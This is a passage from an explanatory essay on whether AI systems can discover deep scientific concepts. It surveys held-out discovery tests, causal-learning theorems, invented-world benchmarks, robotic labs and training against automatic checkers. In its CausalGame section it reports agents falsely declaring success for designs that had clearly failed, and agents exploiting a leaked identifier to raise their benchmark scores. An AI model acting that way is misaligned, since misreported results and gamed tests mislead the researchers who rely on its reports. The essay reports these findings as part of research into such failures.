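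How researchers select a success also matters. If they generate 1,000 answers and a physicist finds one that sounds like quantum theory, the physicist has done part of the work, because the model did not identify the right answer. This kind of selection may partly explain the remark about pulses of light. A model that has the concept should be able to pick out its best answer and defend it. It should also derive something the experimenter did not ask about, such as why red light frees no electrons from sodium.

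Benrimoh and colleagues do not specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce. They also propose a second version of the test, in which a system receives everything known today and has to make a new breakthrough. This avoids leaks because nobody has written down the answer. They mention an encouraging precedent from 2025, when an AI system given only introductory information proposed a microbiology hypothesis that matched findings a research team had not yet published.

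### Recent papers as the future

Every model's training text ends at some date, so even a modern model trained on the whole web, rather than on old books, can be tested on ideas that appeared after its cutoff. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) first proposed turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their field's technical terms, so that a model could not simply recognise the discovery and recite the answer. But a model that has read about the discovery still has the idea in its weights, even if the puzzle doesn't name it.

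In a later version of the study, Mishra and colleagues used 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, whose submission deadline fell after the models' training data ended. A language model turned each paper's summary into a problem statement without the solution. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism. According to an automatic judge, they produced a workable solution to more than 70 per cent of the problems, but fewer than 19 per cent of the solutions closely matched the published one.

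The researchers take the gap between these numbers as a sign that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers. That inference is reasonable but limited, because the judge only read the proposals, and a method that sounds workable may fail when somebody tries it. The judge was also one of the models that had written solutions.

Twenty human researchers also compared the model's proposals with published solutions to problems from the 2026 conference, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they chose the model's proposal as more likely to solve the problem 73.5 per cent of the time. They saw no significant difference in feasibility. However, they too judged the ideas without testing them.

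The models did badly when a solution required an idea from a distant field. This part of the study is closest to Einstein's situation, and it suggests that the models were better at recombining familiar methods than at finding unexpected connections. Those models are weaker than today's, and the unit distance proof has since connected number theory with plane geometry. The study also has the same problem as the new mathematics, because a conference paper from 2025 is too recent for anyone to know whether its idea is deep, whereas relativity has had a century of use.

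### Cutting one concept out of modern text

Benson-Tilsen suggested an experiment that would use plenty of modern text and test for a concept already known to be deep. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from the training data but leave in material on momentum and rotation. They would then give the trained model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum correctly. He said success would surprise and impress him.

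For an object moving in a circle, angular momentum is

L = m · r · v

where m is its mass, r the radius and v the speed. Suppose a ball on a string circles at 2 metres per second with a radius of 1 metre. If someone pulls the string in until the radius is half a metre, the ball speeds up to 4 metres per second, and L stays the same. A model could notice from a few such cases that r · v is constant, much as BACON found Kepler's third law. Having the concept would mean using it elsewhere, for instance to explain why a spinning top stays upright or why a collapsing star spins faster.

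One participant in the discussion expected a reasoning model to manage the first step if it saw several problems in which the same quantity was useful. Given further sets of problems that required summing that quantity, the model might develop something that deserved to be called the concept. Benson-Tilsen then looked into the history and decided that his own example was confused. Physicists now define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying two directed quantities that is much newer than the concept itself. It was unclear whether the cross product should also be removed from the training texts, along with every later idea whose definition depends on angular momentum.

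Kepler's second law shows how hard it would be to remove angular momentum from the training texts. The law says that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept out per second is L/2m, where L is the planet's angular momentum and m is its mass, so the law is equivalent to conservation of angular momentum. Kepler published it decades before Newton's laws of motion. A model trained on texts that include the law can read the central fact about angular momentum without seeing the term. Removing the law would probably mean also removing gyroscopes, electron spin and much of astronomy, and the model would then lack observations that every physicist since Kepler has had.

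## Whether acting on the world supplies what records lack

A learner that only reads is limited to what people happened to record, but one that can act may be able to make the missing observations itself.

### Breaking a correlation on purpose

The shop manager whose prices and advertising always changed together could separate their effects with two coins. Each week, one coin decides whether to cut prices and the other whether to advertise. The two then vary independently, so with enough weeks

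a = (average sales in weeks with a price cut − average sales in other weeks) / size of the cut

whatever the advertising does. If cuts of 10 units bring in 10 extra sales on average, a is 1.

The coin flips also keep the manager from being misled by causes that the ledger leaves out. Sunny weather may bring in customers, and it may once have led the manager to offer more discounts, but it cannot affect a coin flip. Sunny weeks therefore occur about equally often with and without a price cut.

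*Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) reports a similar advantage in a computer system. Models fitted to passive records stayed inaccurate because the records covered only a small part of the system's range. The model steadily improved when the paper's method chose interventions across the whole range.

The manager still has to decide what the coins should control. If most new customers come because of a bus stop outside, experiments with prices and advertising will not reveal it. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 on/off factors have about a million (2²⁰). Changing one factor at a time takes only 20 experiments but misses any effect that requires changing two at once, and 20 factors form 190 pairs. An experimenter therefore has to start with some idea of which variables matter, which the experiments can then correct.

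*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) separated the benefit of choosing a test from the benefit of seeing its result. Its 306 volunteers had to work out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether any one of those objects was enough or all of them had to be present. That makes 32 possible explanations, and no plan can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests. A third of the volunteers chose their own tests, another third watched the same tests and results without choosing, and the rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests.

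When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69 per cent of the people who chose their tests identified exactly the right set, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers, who had the same evidence, and 12 per cent of those who got somebody else's results. A person who picks a test probably already knows which explanations each result would rule out. So a record of good experiments may be less useful to a reader than the experiments were to the person who ran them.

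Language models varied widely on the same task. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials of this harder kind, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in one. The volunteers succeeded in 34 of 51, a lower rate than GPT-5's. When GPT-5 succeeded, it needed about 10 tests, compared with 8.5 for the best human explorers and 11 for all successful volunteers. But the task showed the four objects to both people and models, so neither had to guess that a variable existed.

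### What an agent that copes with change must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. One of its examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that affects their diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot make random decisions to see what happens, so to judge the patients' risks straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

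The proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's decisions. Suppose intensive care is worthwhile when a patient's chance of an emergency exceeds 20 per cent, and that a certain drug causes an emergency with probability x. We tell an ideal doctor that a share q of the patients have taken the drug and that the others cannot have an emergency, but not which patients are which. Each patient's chance is then q · x. If the doctor starts recommending intensive care once q passes 0.5, then

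0.5 · x = 0.2, so x = 0.4

and we have learned the drug's effect just by watching the doctor. With enough mixtures of this kind, one can reconstruct the whole network of causes behind the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than ideal, the reconstruction is only approximate, but its errors shrink along with the agent's.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Its decision must also not affect the environment, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather, so the theorem does not cover experiments. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends it to decisions that do affect the environment.

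Both sides of the dispute can use this theorem. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions, whereas good decisions under enough interventions almost always do. Optimists can infer that training in many changing environments pushes a learner towards real causes. But Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn to cope with the changes if its training data don't determine the causal model. A sceptic can therefore accept the theorem and conclude that nobody can train such an agent on passive records of cells.

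Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose an agent can handle any sequence of up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its behaviour then determines the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

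√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

The proof again relies on choices between two options. For example, a robot with 100 pulls of an unreliable lever might have to choose between aiming for "more than k successes" and "k or fewer". If it switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches about 70, its behaviour implies that the lever works about 70 per cent of the time. But an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its behaviour revealing any of these probabilities.

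Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world from the agents' behaviour. The model improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

This theorem assumes the agent sees the complete state of its world, so it leaves out latent variables, which are the main difficulty in messy domains. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their world. But such a world model need not contain deep concepts. An enormous table with the probability of every next state would satisfy the 2025 theorem, whereas a deep concept replaces such a table with something short. Richens and colleagues also note that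 they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a system trained only on records can learn how to discover causes. Many researchers at the time thought such a system could learn only correlations. The team trained a small network to imitate the recorded actions of an expert program. In each episode, the expert was given a new system of five linked variables. It set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

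In the training records, D never affected E. The researchers then gave the network live systems in which E depended strongly on D. The network had learned from the records how to experiment, and by experimenting on these systems it detected the link. It then used the link to earn close to the best possible reward.

In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode. The network learned to test just those five, even in combinations it had never seen. However, a cue told it which five mattered, so it did not have to guess, as a scientist would.

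Explanations helped a great deal. In one set of training records, the correct object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the choices alone could not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape when the three properties no longer singled out the same object. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of a related task. Given four worked examples in the prompt, it could find a relevant property that had never mattered in those examples, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

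Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data need not be purely observational, since it can include records of other people's experiments. A system can therefore learn how to experiment from data alone, though it must still run its own experiments to get their results. Sceptics may still be right that a cell atlas lacks the variation needed to separate causes. But a model trained on such records can gather new data by experimenting if someone gives it a laboratory.

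The systems in the 2023 study were small and had no feedback loops, and their designers had already divided them into variables. Researchers have since tested whether language models can succeed with fewer of these simplifications.

### Invented worlds with hidden rules

An invented world is useful for this purpose because researchers know its rules and a model cannot have read about them. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes tests by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built Albert, a system that divides scientific work among several agents. One makes initial observations, another proposes cautious and risky theories, and others direct the work, run experiments and keep notes.

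Albert entered five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each had hidden rules unlike those on Earth. The researchers ran Albert with different language models and compared how well they did. Performance had risen sharply in the six months before the June report, but it varied a lot between models and between worlds.

In a separate test, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible alloy, paying for each experiment and deciding when to stop. ARIA compared four versions of Albert, some of which could write their own optimisation code and keep a long-term memory of strategies. Adding this software alone brought almost no benefit.

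*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces and measured prediction and explanation separately. An agent could place particles, watch how they moved and revise its theory over several rounds. To pass, it had to predict new movements with an error below 10 per cent of their variance and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation.

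| Model | Typical prediction error | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 5% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 predicted best but passed fewer worlds than Claude. Their average explanation scores are too close to rank them, and another Claude model did the grading. The models differed more clearly in how they used extra experiments. Claude's explanations kept improving up to 16 rounds, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after about four, though its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers.

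They also repeated the test with particles in random positions. Random positions already provide independent variation, so any advantage from choosing positions comes from knowing where to look. The two strongest models did better when they chose the positions, while the open models did about equally well either way. Even the strongest models failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension. Being able to act does not reveal a hidden variable unless the learner tests for one. In one failure, for example, the force changed over time, and the agent had not measured at enough different moments to notice.

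A hidden variable can also make the evidence misleading. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 language models to design drones that would survive a dangerous mission. The models could inspect damage only on the drones that returned. In some scenarios, a working antenna gave away a drone's position, so a broken antenna helped it survive.

Suppose a storm breaks the antennas of half of 100 drones, and 90 per cent of the drones with broken antennas return but only 50 per cent of the others do. Broken antennas will then appear on 64 per cent of the returning drones (45 out of 70), and a careless designer will strengthen the antenna. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected, as MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) explains.

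Each agent could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. The best model's designs survived 68 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 85 per cent for the best possible designs. Only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, and even winning designs usually came with poor explanations.

Some of the shortfall in survival may come from the small budget. An agent that tested one basic design and then a change to each of the seven drone parts would have only 25 drones per batch, and chance would typically shift each comparison by 12 or 13 percentage points. But the small budget does not explain why agents abandoned good designs they had already found, or why 39 sessions ended with the agent declaring success for a design that had clearly failed. Some agents worked out the hidden scenario from a leaked identifier instead of from the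 simulated world, which raised survival by 18.5 points on the affected trials until the researchers fixed the leak.

Newer models are much better at exploring, at least in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its written notes. When it could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels.

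The model's notes contained short symbolic rules for how objects behave, which it used to plan several moves ahead. In a maze game where it could also run code, it wrote a program to model the guards' patrols and compared the program's predictions with what happened. The model was making constructive use of a summary it had worked out for itself. But the games are deterministic, so one clear test can settle a question, whereas a cell or an economy may respond differently each time to the same test.

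### From games to real laboratories

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with minimal human intervention.

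Yeast is a good test of the argument about variation because biologists can switch off its genes one at a time, whereas passive records rarely show the effect of changing one gene alone. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which make roughly 18 million pairs and 36 billion trios, so a robot studying how genes work together still has to choose which combinations to try.

Other automated laboratories work day and night on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, asks whether people can trust them to get it right. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists. But the evidence that these systems can test a hypothesis and use the result to form a better one is still often anecdotal, and each biomedical test is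 slow, costly and only partly informative.

The last of these is easy to underestimate. A yes-or-no test that is always right can provide one bit of information, so ten well-chosen tests can pick one hypothesis out of about a thousand. If the test is right only 80 per cent of the time, it provides at most

1 + 0.8 · log₂(0.8) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits

and the same search takes about 36 tests on average, even with ideal choices. If each test takes a week and depends on the result of the last, that is most of a year. More robots can run more tests at once, but they cannot shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the one before.

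People may also continue to choose the questions. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey such systems in *Autonomous scientific discovery* and expect AI to do large-scale exploration while people remain central to framing problems and judging results.

### Practising against a checker

Mathematics and programming offer much faster feedback. In a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same problem and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes each answer more or less likely according to

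r − (average reward for the group)

If one answer in eight is right, it gets 7/8 and each wrong answer gets −1/8. The model therefore becomes more likely to reason in the way that worked, even if no one ever wrote it down.

If all eight answers are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a correct answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Training therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve sometimes, and developers have to supply problems that get gradually harder.

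A computer can check mathematical proofs because the rules of valid proof can be written into a program. It can also test code by running it, for example by giving a sorting program a thousand lists and checking whether each comes out in order. Such tests are less complete than a proof, since a program can pass them all and fail on the next list.

No program can check a claim about a cell in this way, because the answer depends on facts the program doesn't contain. A simulated cell would respond instantly, but its makers would have to know the rules the learner is supposed to discover. Training would then reward agreement with the simulator, including its mistakes. Zahavy's idea of letting a learner experiment in a simulated world has the same problem. In a simulator based on Newton's laws, everything in the falling lift would fall together, so a learner might think of the equivalence principle.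 But the same simulator would contradict the theory Einstein built on that principle, because Mercury's orbit would lack its extra turn.

In economics, anyone can check a forecast once the year is over, but as with the shop's sales, this tests only the prediction, not the explanation of the causes.

Invented worlds may offer a partial way round this, because their makers know the answers. MBZUAI reports that the CausalGame team wants to use such worlds to train agents as well as test them. An agent could practise looking for hidden causes there, with its answers checked, and then apply the skill in a real laboratory. It is uncertain whether the skill would transfer. Chess and Go programs, which had perfect checkers, became superhuman only at those games. Wiemann and colleagues expect that training could raise scores on their benchmark, but caution that higher scores would not show a general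 improvement at scientific discovery.

### The work that papers leave out

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* offers another explanation for why AI has advanced faster in programming than in science. Programmers leave a detailed record of their work. The code-sharing site GitHub has 28 million public repositories, which preserve successive versions of programs along with bug reports and discussions of proposed changes. A model can learn from these records how somebody noticed a mistake, tried a fix that failed and then found one that worked.

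A scientific paper mostly contains the end product and seldom records how the researchers chose the experiment, what went wrong in their first attempts or what a colleague said that changed their minds. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn to experiment from records of an expert's actions, but published science contains few such records. This scarcity supports a similar argument by Benson-Tilsen.

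Mathematics complicates this explanation. Mathematicians also publish tidy proofs without the false starts, yet AI has solved problems they had failed to solve for decades. The essay answers that mathematics is largely text and computers can check it, so developers can generate the missing practice material. This suggests that a record of the process matters less when a learner can practise against a checker. Biology and economics usually lack both the record and the checker.

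The essay recommends keeping structured logs of experiments and using software that captures the "messy middle of research". AI-run laboratories could produce such records as they work, since a computer can save every hypothesis, failed test and change of plan. Zitnik similarly proposes that AI keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it. Later models could learn from the failures as well as the papers. However, the first records will mostly show how today's AI systems do research, including their tendency to settle on an explanation too early.
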